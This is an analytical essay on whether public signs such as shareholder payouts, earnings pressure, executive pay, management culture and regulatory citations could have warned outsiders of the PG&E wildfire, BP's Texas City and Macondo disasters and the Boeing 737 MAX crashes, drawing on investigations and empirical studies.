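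PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. According to Reorg, it called its ability to raise equity "crucial" to getting out, so it reserved the right to object to a ban on dividends. Investors are less willing to buy new shares in a utility that cannot pay dividends. The state regulator declined to take a position because it judged the reasonableness of a utility's expenses in its own proceedings. PG&E's lawyers did not contest the final terms, a small concession since the company had already stopped paying dividends.

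PG&E suspended its dividend in late 2017, as the Associated Press noted in *Judge takes oversight of PG&E's wildfire prevention plans*. It paid shareholders nothing in the months before the 2018 Camp Fire, the deadliest fire in California's history. Anyone treating high dividends as a sign of danger would have become less worried about PG&E just before the fire.

### Why a payout alone proves little

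At a large company, someone at a refinery or a power line asks for a sum, and a manager with a budget target approves or refuses it. The company does not divide a single pot of money between shareholders and repair crews. BP could have met the Texas City study team's 2002 request for $235 million with about 3 percent of what it spent on buybacks in 2004. BP had the money, so the decision must have depended on something else, in this case the cost targets that senior managers had set. They might have set the same targets in a year with no buybacks.

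The link is more complicated for a utility, because regulators set its prices. They normally let it earn a return on capital spending, such as new towers and wires, so its shareholders gain when it replaces old equipment. They also expect it to raise some of the money from investors, who want dividends, so paying a steady dividend may make it easier to finance a safer grid. Tree trimming, by contrast, is an operating expense, on which a utility usually earns no return. If a utility spends less on such work than its regulators allowed for, it can keep the difference until they next set its prices, unless they have required a refund. Outsiders worried about a utility's dividends should therefore pay more attention to its operating work than to its construction.

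Payouts are also common at companies that have no disaster, since profitable, established companies usually pay dividends and many buy back shares when they have more cash than good projects. Boeing's payouts rose with its free cash flow and BP's with the price of oil, so most investors would have taken both as signs of health. No one has shown that high payouts are more common at firms that later have a disaster, and there is little reason to expect a large difference.

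An outsider needs evidence that someone inside the firm asked for a particular piece of safety work and that the firm refused or postponed it to save money. The payout then becomes relevant, because it shows that the firm could have paid for the work. Staff at PG&E, BP's Texas City refinery and Boeing had made such requests, but all of the requests stayed internal, while the payouts were public.

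### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

Researchers have made more progress with a related sign, which is how close a company comes to the profit investors expect. Stock analysts forecast each company's earnings per share every quarter, and a company's share price can drop sharply if it falls even slightly short. When eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, its shares fell 22 percent.

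Buybacks can help managers reach these targets by leaving fewer shares to divide the profit among. Boeing's profit fell 5 percent in 2015, but its earnings per share rose from $7.38 to $7.44. A manager without spare cash for buybacks has other options, such as cutting the training budget or asking staff to work faster.

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether workers were injured more often at companies that only just met their earnings forecasts. They used injury records that OSHA collected from individual American workplaces between 2002 and 2011, and matched each workplace to its parent company, which gave them more than 35,000 yearly records from 868 companies. They then compared companies that met the forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share with companies that missed it or beat it by more.

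The median workplace at companies that only just met their earnings forecasts had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in a year, compared with 3.69 at other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, Caskey and Ozel's own summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the gap at roughly 12 percent after allowing for other differences between the companies. The gap matters to the people who get hurt, but it would not help an outsider much in telling a dangerous company from a safe one, since a workplace with 1,000 employees would have about 42 injuries a year instead of 37.

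Caskey and Ozel also looked for the mechanism. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where each employee produced more, which fits with people working faster or for longer hours. Injuries were also higher where companies had cut discretionary spending. This is a rough measure of safety spending, which companies do not publish, so the researchers used a broad category of overheads that includes it.

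Later studies found similar patterns in emissions. *Meet, beat, and pollute* (Thomas, Yao and colleagues, 2022) found that American companies released 15 percent more toxic material when they just met or beat earnings forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that Chinese state-owned companies under earnings pressure emitted more toxic gas, apparently because they spent less on controlling it. Emissions are more closely related to process safety than sprains and cuts are, because they depend on equipment and maintenance. But a company's routine emissions can rise without making an explosion more likely.

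Raghunandan (2021) found that companies that just met forecasts were nearly 14 percent more likely to cheat their workers of pay, for example by making them record fewer hours than they had worked. This supports the idea that managers under pressure cut corners in general. It also raises a small doubt about the injury results, because OSHA calculates injury rates per hour worked, so a company that underreports hours will appear to have a higher rate than it does.

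### How far the studies show cause and effect

Caskey and Ozel's comparison is persuasive because injuries were most common at companies that just met their forecasts, where a small spending cut could turn a miss into a success. Other differences between companies could explain a gap in injuries, but two likely ones don't fit this pattern. If strong demand had raised both earnings and injuries by increasing overtime, injuries should have been most common at companies that beat their forecasts easily. Bad management could both hurt workers and make forecasts harder to meet, but then companies that just missed should have looked as bad as those that just succeeded.

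The gap was also smaller where managers had more to lose from injuries. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower where unions were strong, and 4.8 percent lower in states where employers paid high premiums for workers' compensation insurance. Rates were also lower at companies that depended on government contracts, since agencies can reject bidders with poor safety records. We would expect this pattern if managers were trading safety for earnings. But the companies weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and unionized firms differ from others in more than their safety rules.

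Stronger evidence comes from changes that managers did not choose. A 2018 working paper reported worse safety at companies that were close to missing a forecast and then faced an unexpectedly large tax bill. A tax bill does not directly make a factory floor more dangerous, so if injuries rise after one, the most likely explanation is a shortage of money.

In *Financing constraints and workplace safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates rose when companies had more debt or lost cash flow, and fell when extra cash came in. If bad management alone caused the injuries, a windfall should not have reduced them. They also found that companies lost value as injuries increased, so shareholders did not necessarily gain from saving on safety.

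Cohn and Wardlaw's result fits poorly with the usual complaint about buybacks, because they found danger at companies that were short of cash, and a company that buys back billions of dollars of shares has plenty. Boeing in 2018 and BP in 2004 were very different from the struggling companies in their data. Heavy payouts can create a shortage later by using up the reserves that would have carried a company through a bad year, and Boeing had almost no equity left by the end of 2018. But that would be a warning about the following years and wouldn't explain the decisions Boeing had already made about the MAX.

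Pressure from investors seems to do harm even where cash is not short. Qian, Crilly and colleagues (2023) found that injury rates were 10 percent higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, in *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety*, found that safety improved in the two years after private equity firms took companies off the stock market. This is surprising because buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which was associated with more injuries in the earlier study. One explanation is that managers no longer had to satisfy analysts every quarter. Another is that the new owners wanted a clean safety record to show the next buyer. If the second explanation is right, private owners who do not plan to sell would have less reason to improve safety.

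Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workplaces that were easy to reach from headquarters usually had fewer violations, but that the pattern reversed when the company was under earnings pressure. Presumably these sites usually did better because senior managers visited more often. BP's refinery workers might have recognized the reversal. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that close attention from headquarters makes a site safer, since managers may be visiting to discuss costs.

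### Common injuries and rare disasters

Nearly all of these researchers measured ordinary injuries, violations or emissions, because disasters are too rare to compare statistically. A sample of 868 companies over ten years might include a handful of accidents on the scale of Texas City, too few to detect a difference of 12 percent. Caskey and Ozel also left out regulated companies, so their results may not apply to a utility like PG&E.

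Their measure would have been misleading at Texas City in any case, since the refinery's injury rate was at its lowest while BP was pressing it to cut costs. Financial pressure may affect process safety more than common injuries, since managers can put off replacing a corroded pipe for years before anyone notices. It could also affect process safety less, if managers are more careful with equipment that could kill people. Nobody knows which is true, because there have been too few disasters to study.

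Suppose that earnings pressure raises the rate of disasters by the same proportion as the rate of injuries, and that one large plant in a thousand has a disaster each year. A plant whose owner had just met its forecast would then have a yearly risk of about 1.1 in a thousand. That might be a reason for a regulator to inspect it rather than an otherwise identical plant, but not for a neighbor to move away.

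Airlines offer the best chance of studying serious accidents directly, because regulators have recorded them for decades. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) used data on 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Most of these accidents were far less serious than a crash, since the official definition includes events such as a passenger breaking a leg in turbulence. The finding also links accidents to low profits, so it would have suggested a lower risk at Boeing and BP. BP announced record results about six weeks before the Texas City explosion, and Boeing did the same about six weeks before the second MAX crash.

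## Did finance-led management displace engineers at Boeing and BP?

The best-known explanation of the 737 MAX crashes starts with Boeing's 1997 merger with its rival McDonnell Douglas, 21 years before the first crash. According to this explanation, managers who cared about finance took over a company that engineers had run, and bad decisions followed. Critics tell a similar story about BP under John Browne, its chief executive from 1995 to 2007.

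The argument is that new leaders changed what the company rewarded, that the new rewards left engineers with less power to stop bad decisions, that this loss of power contributed to the accidents, and that outsiders could see all this as it happened. Some of these claims could be true without the others, but the last must hold for the change to count as a public warning sign. There is good evidence that priorities changed, much of it published at the time. Whether engineers lost power is less clear at Boeing than at BP, and the link to the accidents is the hardest claim to establish.

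### New priorities at Boeing

McDonnell Douglas was the weaker company in its merger with Boeing, but its chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became president of the merged company, second only to Boeing's Phil Condit. Stonecipher collected daily cash-flow reports and urged Boeing's engineers to study financial data, according to *The Seattle Times*' *New bottom line is retirement* (2002). A new finance chief taught managers to work out which aircraft programs created value for shareholders and which destroyed it. Useem (2000) reported in *Boeing VS. Boeing*, an article for *Fortune*, that more than one analyst called the merger a "reverse takeover."

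In 2004, Stonecipher, by then chief executive, told the *Chicago Tribune* that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm," a remark the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quoted in its report on the MAX. He added that Boeing was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money.

It is less clear that the merger caused the change, because managers at the old Boeing already had good reason to worry about costs. Ron Woodard, a member of Boeing's old guard who ran the airliner business, had discounted planes heavily to win 67 percent of the market, and the factories could not keep up with the orders. In October 1997, two months after the merger closed, Boeing had to stop its 737 and 747 lines for 25 days, and it reported its first annual loss in half a century. Staff were still tracking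 parts with a manual system from the Second World War, and about 30 percent of drawings had a wrong part number. When Stonecipher asked at the Renton plant how much money was tied up in a fuselage, nobody could tell him. Almost any new president would have started asking about money. Some of the changes probably improved the aircraft too, since workers on the 747 no longer had to trim panels that didn't fit.

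### Whether Boeing's engineers lost the power to object

In February 2000, about 19,500 of the 20,900 engineers and technicians represented by Boeing's white-collar union went on strike, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strike echoes in white-collar world*. The union's director, Charles Bofferding, said the key issue was respect and accused Boeing of being obsessed with short-term costs since the merger. *Prideless In Seattle* (Braham, 2000) reported that Boeing's head of personnel had recently said the company was moving away from a time when engineers were "the center of the universe." Unions have an interest in presenting a pay dispute as a matter of principle, and the engineers did want bonuses like those Boeing had given its machinists. But one engineer put the sum in dispute at only about $40 million over three years.

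The strike also showed how much power the engineers still had. Before Boeing could deliver an airliner, more than 50 engineers might have to sign off on it on behalf of the FAA. According to the union, all but 24 of the 416 engineers in the Seattle area with this authority had stopped work. The walkout delayed at least 50 aircraft, and after 40 days Boeing made significant concessions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *White-collar Boeing strike sends message*. The FAA later let Boeing appoint and manage the engineers who certified its work, and this regulatory decision may have reduced the engineers' power more than anything Stonecipher did.

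A year after the strike, Boeing announced that it would move its headquarters away from Seattle, and it soon chose Chicago. Boeing (2001) wanted a smaller head office, focused on shareholder value and "separate from our existing operations." Critics say the move cut Boeing's leaders off from its engineers. Useem argued this in *The Atlantic* after the crashes, according to Intelligent Aerospace's *The long-forgotten flight that sent Boeing off course* (2019).

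But only about 500 jobs were due to move, and the airliner division kept its own headquarters, managers and engineers in the Seattle area. Boeing wanted to move partly because its top executives overshadowed the head of that division, Alan Mulally. Customers who came to buy airplanes sometimes asked to see Condit, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing to move headquarters out of Seattle; manufacturing jobs stay* (2001).

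The distance between Boeing's Chicago headquarters and its engineers explains little about MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX crashes. The House Committee found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Another engineer had raised a concern in 2015 about its reliance on a single sensor. He could ask about the problem but could not insist on a change, which fits the idea that engineers had lost power. However, Boeing kept the single sensor largely because other engineers had assumed that pilots would react quickly.

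Current and former employees told the Committee that schedules and costs had gradually displaced technical judgment. Their accounts agree, but the employees were looking back after two crashes.

### BP's independent business units

Browne bought Amoco and then another American oil company, Arco, and ran the enlarged BP as a collection of business units. The head of each unit had a performance contract that was weighted heavily toward financial results, and had wide freedom in how to meet it. After the mergers, BP split its process safety staff among different parts of the company. Merritt told Congress that this had saved money but left a weaker group of specialists, who no longer reported to senior refining executives.

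The process safety manager at Texas City did not report to BP's vice president for health, safety and environment, according to Engineers Ireland. The vice president's staff wrote safety standards for BP's sites but had no role in ensuring that the sites met them. An engineer at the refinery who thought the blowdown drum was dangerous could therefore appeal only to managers whom BP judged on cost.

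Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books about both BP disasters, regards this structure as one of their main causes. He argues that engineers cannot easily resist a boss who is responsible for cost and schedule, and that they should instead report through a separate line to someone near the top of the company. Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo also name BP's structure as a contributing factor in the Macondo blowout.

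The case is stronger for BP than for Boeing because investigators found the same weakness at several sites. Merritt connected the company's decentralized management with the fire and other incidents at Grangemouth in 2000. In 2006 corroded BP pipelines leaked oil in Alaska, and consultants found that the corrosion group was four levels below the senior managers there. Yet BP organized its other units in much the same way, so the structure can't explain why Texas City exploded and the others did not.

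It also explains less about Macondo. BP's engineers there planned the cement job and the deep plug themselves, and a separate reporting line helps only if an engineer wants to object. BP's leaders already knew that the company had lost engineering skills. In 2006 Tony Hayward, who succeeded Browne as chief executive the next year, told employees in America that BP had to restore the skills Browne had cut, according to a *Sunday Times* article that Leggett reposted. The well blew out three years after Hayward took over.

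### What the chief executives had studied

If finance specialists had displaced engineers, the change ought to be visible in the training of the people at the top. Mostly it isn't.

| Chief executive | Years in the job | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Phil Condit, Boeing | 1996–2003 | Engineering |
| Harry Stonecipher, Boeing | 2003–2005 | Physics |
| James McNerney, Boeing | 2005–2015 | Business |
| Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing | 2015–2019 | Engineering |
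| John Browne, BP | 1995–2007 | Physics, then business |
| Tony Hayward, BP | 2007–2010 | Geology |

Condit had become known as an aerodynamicist and led the development of the 777. Stonecipher spent more than 25 years in General Electric's aircraft engine business. Muilenburg, an engineer who had worked at Boeing for his whole career, was in charge when the FAA certified the MAX and during both crashes.

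McNerney is the exception, and he matters because Boeing launched the MAX under him in 2011. Boeing had an earlier chief executive who was not an engineer, although an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls McNerney the first. William Allen, a lawyer, ran the company from 1945 to 1968 and led it into the jet age, according to HistoryLink's *Allen, William McPherson (1900-1985)* (2005). Under Allen, Boeing staked three-fifths of its assets on the 707, the sort of technical gamble that engineers later complained the company would no longer take. An outsider who judged chief executives by their degrees would have worried about Allen but not Muilenburg.

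The same article warns against assuming that engineers are good and managers bad. It cites emails in which Boeing staff boasted of having "tricked" regulators into accepting that pilots needed no new training.

### Other explanations for the MAX

Competition explains the decision to build the MAX at least as well as the merger does. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner division, James Albaugh, told employees that he doubted the case for putting new engines on the 737 and that Boeing should probably build a new small airplane instead. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, called McNerney to say he was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By July American had ordered 260 Airbus planes and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s. Boeing announced the MAX in August. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost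 about $3 billion to develop and a new airplane about $10 billion.

Almost any management about to lose a large customer to Airbus, the only other company making airliners of that size, would have preferred the cheaper option of putting new engines on the 737, whether or not it was devoted to shareholder value. Airbus, which had not merged with McDonnell Douglas, had also chosen to put new engines on an old design. Boeing had been producing new versions of the 737 since long before its 1997 merger.

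The old airframe also mattered. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines in a position that made MCAS necessary. The Airbus A320 is two decades newer and stands taller. The certification process is another explanation, because the FAA left so much of the work to Boeing that it made its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. A more demanding regulator might have caught the fault no matter how much Boeing's managers cared about costs.

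Boeing's management still bears responsibility, because it chose how to respond to Airbus. The clearest sign of its financial priorities was the promise that pilots would need no simulator training.

### What outsiders read at the time

Most of the argument about Boeing was in print 18 years before the crashes. In 2000, Useem described the strike, the cuts to research and the clash between the two companies' cultures. In Boeing's surveys, the share of employees who rated it well against other employers had fallen from 61 to 39 percent in two years. Jim Collins, who had used Boeing as a model of lasting success in a bestselling book, said that if McDonnell's outlook took over, the company was "doomed to mediocrity." Several stock analysts in the article thought the changes were overdue.

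The most detailed warning came from inside Boeing. In *Out-Sourced Profits*, a paper for an internal symposium, Hart-Smith (2001) argued that the company was handing its profits to suppliers along with the work. Hart-Smith was a senior engineer from the Douglas side of the merger, and he had watched suppliers make all the money on the DC-10 while Douglas absorbed the overruns. When a company outsources a part, he explained, it still has to write the specification, supervise the supplier and fix whatever doesn't fit. Accountants book those costs as overhead on the work that remains in-house. That work then looks expensive, so managers outsource more of it.

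He also attacked a popular measure called return on net assets, which is profit divided by the value of what a company owns. Managers can raise it by increasing profit or by selling assets such as factories, and selling is quicker. If they keep selling factories, the company eventually has too little work of its own to train the engineers who would design its next airplane.

Boeing had marked the paper as proprietary, but staff leaked it to the unions and posted it on factory noticeboards. The Seattle Times made it public in March 2003 in *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work*, which quoted a Deutsche Bank analyst dismissing it as "more of a rant than anything." Hart-Smith turned out to be right about the money. Boeing outsourced much of its next airliner, the 787, and by early 2015 it had lost more than $26 billion building the aircraft, not counting development costs.

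But his paper was not about accidents, and it cited the newer 737's fuselage as an example of good planning. Collins had not predicted accidents either, only mediocrity. Someone who believed both men might have sold Boeing's shares but would have had no particular reason to avoid its airplanes. The warning also had no date, and a passenger who began avoiding Boeing in 2000 would have done so for 18 years before the first MAX crash.

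The shift toward shareholders did not set Boeing apart either. David Gelles, a *New York Times* reporter who covered the crashes, believes that this culture contributed to them. But he told WTTW, Chicago's public television station, that many listed companies had put the same emphasis on satisfying shareholders, and he cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from one company. If most large companies changed in this way, the change has a likelihood ratio close to one, so it barely helps to identify which of them will have a safety failure. The public evidence about BP was more useful, because in 2003, two years before the Texas City explosion, the British regulator's report on Grangemouth had linked BP's management structure to major accidents.

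### Stock options and product recalls

Researchers have compared companies on one part of this argument, chief executive pay. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the share price rises, the executive can make a large profit, but if it falls, the executive loses only the value of the option. Someone paid mainly in options therefore has more to gain from a risky decision than to lose.

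Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, tested whether this affects product safety. They studied companies in two industries that the Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, all with at least $10 million in sales and assets, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. For each company, they averaged the share of the chief executive's pay that came as options over two years and counted product recalls in the following year. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them. The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives and for those who had founded the company, as the heads of several AI labs did.

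Measuring pay before the recalls makes it less likely that the recalls influenced the pay. But boards don't grant stock options at random, and a board that wants bold growth may choose both a bolder executive and a riskier product. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. The sample included neither aircraft nor refineries.

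Outsiders can check this sign because American listed companies must publish their chief executives' pay every year. It also avoids the problem with judging executives by their degrees, because an engineer paid in stock options has the same reason to take risks as an accountant paid the same way.

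## Citations, fines and earlier accidents as predictors of disaster

A regulator's record on a company concerns safety more directly than an executive's pay does. When inspectors find that a company has broken a safety rule, they can issue a citation, a formal notice that usually carries a fine. The public can request many of these citations, and serious accidents also tend to become public, especially when someone has died. But BP's Texas City refinery had few citations before its explosion, and Boeing's penalties before the first MAX crash had nothing to do with the MAX. By April 2010, BP had hundreds of severe citations, all at refineries, but its next disaster happened on a drilling rig.

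### Texas City before the explosion

Ten people died at the Texas City refinery in the 20 years before March 2005. Over the same period OSHA proposed $270,255 in fines there and collected $77,860 after negotiations, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007). OSHA collected less than $8,000 per death, so anyone who judged the refinery by its fines would have thought its problems were small.

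The accidents were a better guide. The refinery's three major accidents in 2004 killed three workers and included a fire that cost $30 million. Reporters and neighbors could have known about these, but not that the drum that overflowed in 2005 belonged to a system with eight known earlier releases of flammable vapor, only three of which the refinery had investigated. After two serious incidents in 1994, staff planned a review of whether the system was adequate, but nobody completed it.

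A thorough inspector might have discovered this. Federal rules also required a study of the tower's pressure relief system, and by 2005 the study was 13 years overdue. But OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals, and such visits are usually shorter and narrower.

Texas City was one of many plants that OSHA rarely inspected. Between 1995 and 2005, only about one in 500 plants in the high-hazard industries OSHA targeted got a planned process safety inspection each year. British inspectors visited every such plant every five years, and inspectors in Contra Costa County, California, did so every three. OSHA's head of enforcement, Richard Fairfax, replied that the agency had worked hard to send its inspectors "to where we think we need to be," according to CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites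 Lax Oversight*. In practice, those places were workplaces with high injury rates, which did not include Texas City.

### How BP came to have 97 percent of the worst citations

OSHA fined BP $21 million after the explosion, and in September 2005 BP signed a settlement that gave it four years to correct the hazards. In March 2006 a corroded BP pipeline in Alaska spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil, and the company later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. The spill was a maintenance failure in BP's oil production business, which also drilled the Macondo well, so it was arguably a more relevant warning for 2010 than anything at a refinery.

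Four more workers died at Texas City between 2006 and 2008, one of them when the top blew off a pressure vessel. On October 30, 2009, six months before the Macondo blowout, OSHA proposed a fine of $87.4 million, the largest in its history. The fine made national news. According to OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet*, inspectors found 270 failures to correct hazards under the 2005 settlement and 439 new willful violations, meaning that BP had either intentionally disregarded the rules or shown plain indifference to safety.

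In May 2010, a few weeks after the blowout, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, published a count of OSHA's refinery citations from June 2007 to February 2010, which it had obtained through records requests. BP had received 829 of the 851 willful citations, or 97 percent. Sunoco, the next most cited company, had eight. These citations were obtainable before the blowout, but nobody had published the total.

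BP's refineries may well have been worse than others, but nowhere near a hundred times worse. OSHA started a national program of refinery inspections in June 2007, and its inspectors typically looked at one or two units per refinery, according to a former Chemical Safety Board investigator who advised the refinery workers' union. The Center for Public Integrity combined these results with those of a separate six-month inspection at Texas City, where OSHA checked whether BP had kept to its settlement. OSHA therefore examined BP much more closely than its competitors.

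OSHA usually issues one citation for a fault however many times it occurs, but in the most serious willful cases it can count every instance, as it did with BP. Of the 439 new violations at Texas City, 411 were deficiencies in individual pressure relief devices, according to PropertyCasualty360's *More Pain at the Pump* (2009). The earlier explosion also made it easier to call a fault willful, since BP could hardly claim that it had not known about the hazard.

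BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, gives a rough idea of the effect. OSHA inspected it partly under the national program and partly to follow up an earlier settlement. In March 2010 the agency announced 42 willful citations, 39 of them issued separately for each instance of a violation, according to Claims Journal. If the Center's total includes these, BP received 42 of the 64 willful citations outside Texas City, or about two-thirds.

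Many of the citations were later withdrawn or overturned. OSHA withdrew 110 of the 439 at Texas City after BP showed that some of the equipment was out of service, exempt from the rule or up to standard, and 57 remained willful, according to *Remarks of Jordan Barab* (Barab, 2012). At Toledo, a judge threw out all but five of 65 willful items and reduced those five to a lower category. On appeal, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission reviewed 56 of the items and upheld two, with a penalty of $7,000 (*Secretary of Labor v. BP Products North America, Inc.*).

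Much of the Toledo case concerned how much pressure may be lost in the pipe leading to a relief valve. OSHA insisted on a limit of 3 percent, but the industry standard allowed more if engineers had analyzed the valve. OSHA's evidence came from consultants whom BP had hired to check all 1,800 relief valves at the refinery, so a company that examined its valves less carefully would have given inspectors less to cite.

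OSHA's finding of 270 uncorrected hazards at Texas City proved much more reliable. OSHA found that it had counted 29 of them twice, and in August 2010 BP agreed to pay all of the remaining $50.6 million. An outsider in early 2010 would have done best to ignore the totals and notice that BP had promised, after 15 deaths, to correct specific hazards, and that OSHA said four years later that it had not finished.

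Even this would not have identified the next refinery to have a deadly accident. On April 2, 2010, a fire killed seven workers at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, owned by another company, Tesoro. State inspectors had cited the refinery in 2008 for 17 serious violations, then dropped 14 of them and cut the fine from $85,700 to $12,250.

### Why Boeing's record looked cleaner

Boeing's best-known safety problem before the MAX was the 787's battery. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the aircraft after batteries overheated on two of them within ten days. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown less than 100,000. Boeing redesigned the battery installation, and flights resumed that spring. Nobody died, but the public could have learned from newspapers that the FAA had approved a Boeing design based on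 a badly mistaken estimate. The FAA also approved MCAS based on a badly mistaken estimate, in that case of how quickly pilots would react.

In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, and up to $24 million more if it broke its promises, to settle a group of FAA enforcement cases. None of the cases concerned the MAX, which had not yet flown. Two months earlier the Transportation Department's inspector general had reported that the FAA had no effective way to decide how many staff it needed to oversee companies that certified their own work, or which risks those staff should focus on. The report was a public warning about the process that would later approve MCAS, but it applied to every manufacturer allowed to certify its own work.

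Delegated oversight tends to keep a company's violation count low. When a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA finds a problem, colleagues may fix it or argue about it, but it does not appear in the public record. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that its failure assessment of MCAS had not analyzed a false reading from a single sensor, and that it had not repeated the assessment after changing MCAS during flight tests. Boeing still concluded that it had broken no rules. The FAA's own review early in 2019 also found no violations, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

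### The Lion Air crash and the FAA's risk estimate

The Lion Air crash was the clearest public sign in any of these cases. It involved a part that later failed again, and every other MAX had the same software. The FAA publicly warned airlines about the sensor on November 7, 2018. New airliners also rarely crash within 17 months of entering service, so the crash had a high likelihood ratio even before anyone knew the cause.

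Outsiders had reasons to discount the Lion Air crash as a warning. Boeing tried to draw attention to the pilots, and anyone who accepted this could believe that a better crew would have coped. On November 27, Boeing officials told the union for American Airlines' pilots that the company had designed MCAS on the assumption that a trained pilot was part of the system. The officials expected to have a software fix in about six weeks.

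Meanwhile, FAA analysts finished estimating the aircraft's risk on December 3, and a review board in Seattle considered their estimate on December 11. The analysts expected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed MCAS, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

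The public learned of the estimate only after the second crash. The *Wall Street Journal* reported parts of it in July 2019, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, and the House committee released the document on December 11, 2019. At a hearing that day, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft at once. FAA head Stephen Dickson conceded that the risk was unacceptable but said the agency had acted by alerting pilots. According to Good Morning America, the analysts meant the estimate to set a timetable for the fix.

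The estimate of fifteen crashes implies only a small risk over a few months, even though the total sounds like an obvious reason to ground an airliner. Spread evenly, the crashes come to one for every 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. With 300 to 400 MAX aircraft in service that winter, the implied chance of another crash before March 10 was only around 1 percent. Officials who believed the estimate could reasonably have thought they had time to wait for new software.

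The weak point in the FAA's internal risk estimate was its assumption that only one crew in a hundred would fail to react in time. If one in four had failed, the risk would have been 25 times higher. The best reason to doubt the estimate was the slow reaction of Boeing's own test pilot in the simulator. Boeing mentioned that test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA about it.

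### Whether violations predict accidents elsewhere

Researchers need many workplaces and many accidents to test the value of safety records properly, so they have mostly studied ordinary injuries. The most careful work used an OSHA program that listed workplaces with high injury rates and chose some of them at random for inspection. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by using a statistical model to choose which workplaces to inspect.

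The model was accurate by the standards of this field, accounting for 68 percent of the variation between workplaces in the number of injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Some of this accuracy must come from size, since workplaces with more employees will have more injuries. Many of the other predictors were past injuries. Johnson and colleagues included whether OSHA had inspected a site before, but not what it had cited there, so their result supports using injury records to predict injuries but does not show whether citations help.

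The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) warned that workplaces with bad records are not necessarily the most dangerous ones today. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, reported that when OSHA chose sites by injury rate alone, it inspected many firms that were obeying the rules and missed others where dangerous conditions had not yet caused serious harm.

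Mines are a better place to test whether citations predict disaster. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1 percent of workplaces a year, so the number of citations depends heavily on which workplaces they inspect. Federal mine inspectors must visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, which makes citation counts easier to compare between mines.

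In *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*, Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014) followed more than 13,000 American mines between 2003 and 2010. They controlled for each mine's injuries in the previous year, so they were testing whether citations improve predictions based on past injuries. Each extra citation was associated with 0.2 to 1.5 percent fewer injuries the next year, depending on the period, probably because managers corrected what the inspectors had found. The size of the fine made almost no difference, and citations for serious hazards predicted injuries no better than citations in general.

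*Poor adherence to dust, noise and safety regulations predict injury rates* (Friedman, Shannon and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite relationship in underground coal mines between 2000 and 2019. Injury rates were 2 percent higher for every ten serious violations in a year, so a mine with 50 more serious violations than another would have an injury rate about 10 percent higher. Neither this effect nor the earlier one is large. The two results are compatible if badly run mines are cited for more violations and then improve after being cited.

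Deaths followed a similar pattern. A coal mine's injury rate was 11.9 percent higher in a year when someone died there, but fell by 10.4 percent the following year. An earlier accident is therefore a poor sign of danger if it frightens managers into fixing the cause. The Lion Air crash was a strong sign because airlines kept flying the MAX with the same software.

A count of violations can also hide the serious ones. A company with 100 minor breaches would look worse than one with a single disabled alarm. Of nearly 44,000 violations that mine inspectors recorded in one six-month period, only 18.8 percent were reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA offers details on ‘significant and substantial’ violations*.

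For chemical plants, accident records are more promising than citations as predictors of disaster, because most plants have hardly any process safety citations. Under an Environmental Protection Agency program, about 15,000 American sites must report their serious accidental releases from the previous five years. These reports at least cover the kind of accident that can become a disaster. But a plant can go five years without a reportable release and still be close to a disaster, and the earlier releases from the drum at Texas City could have warned outsiders only if BP had reported them.

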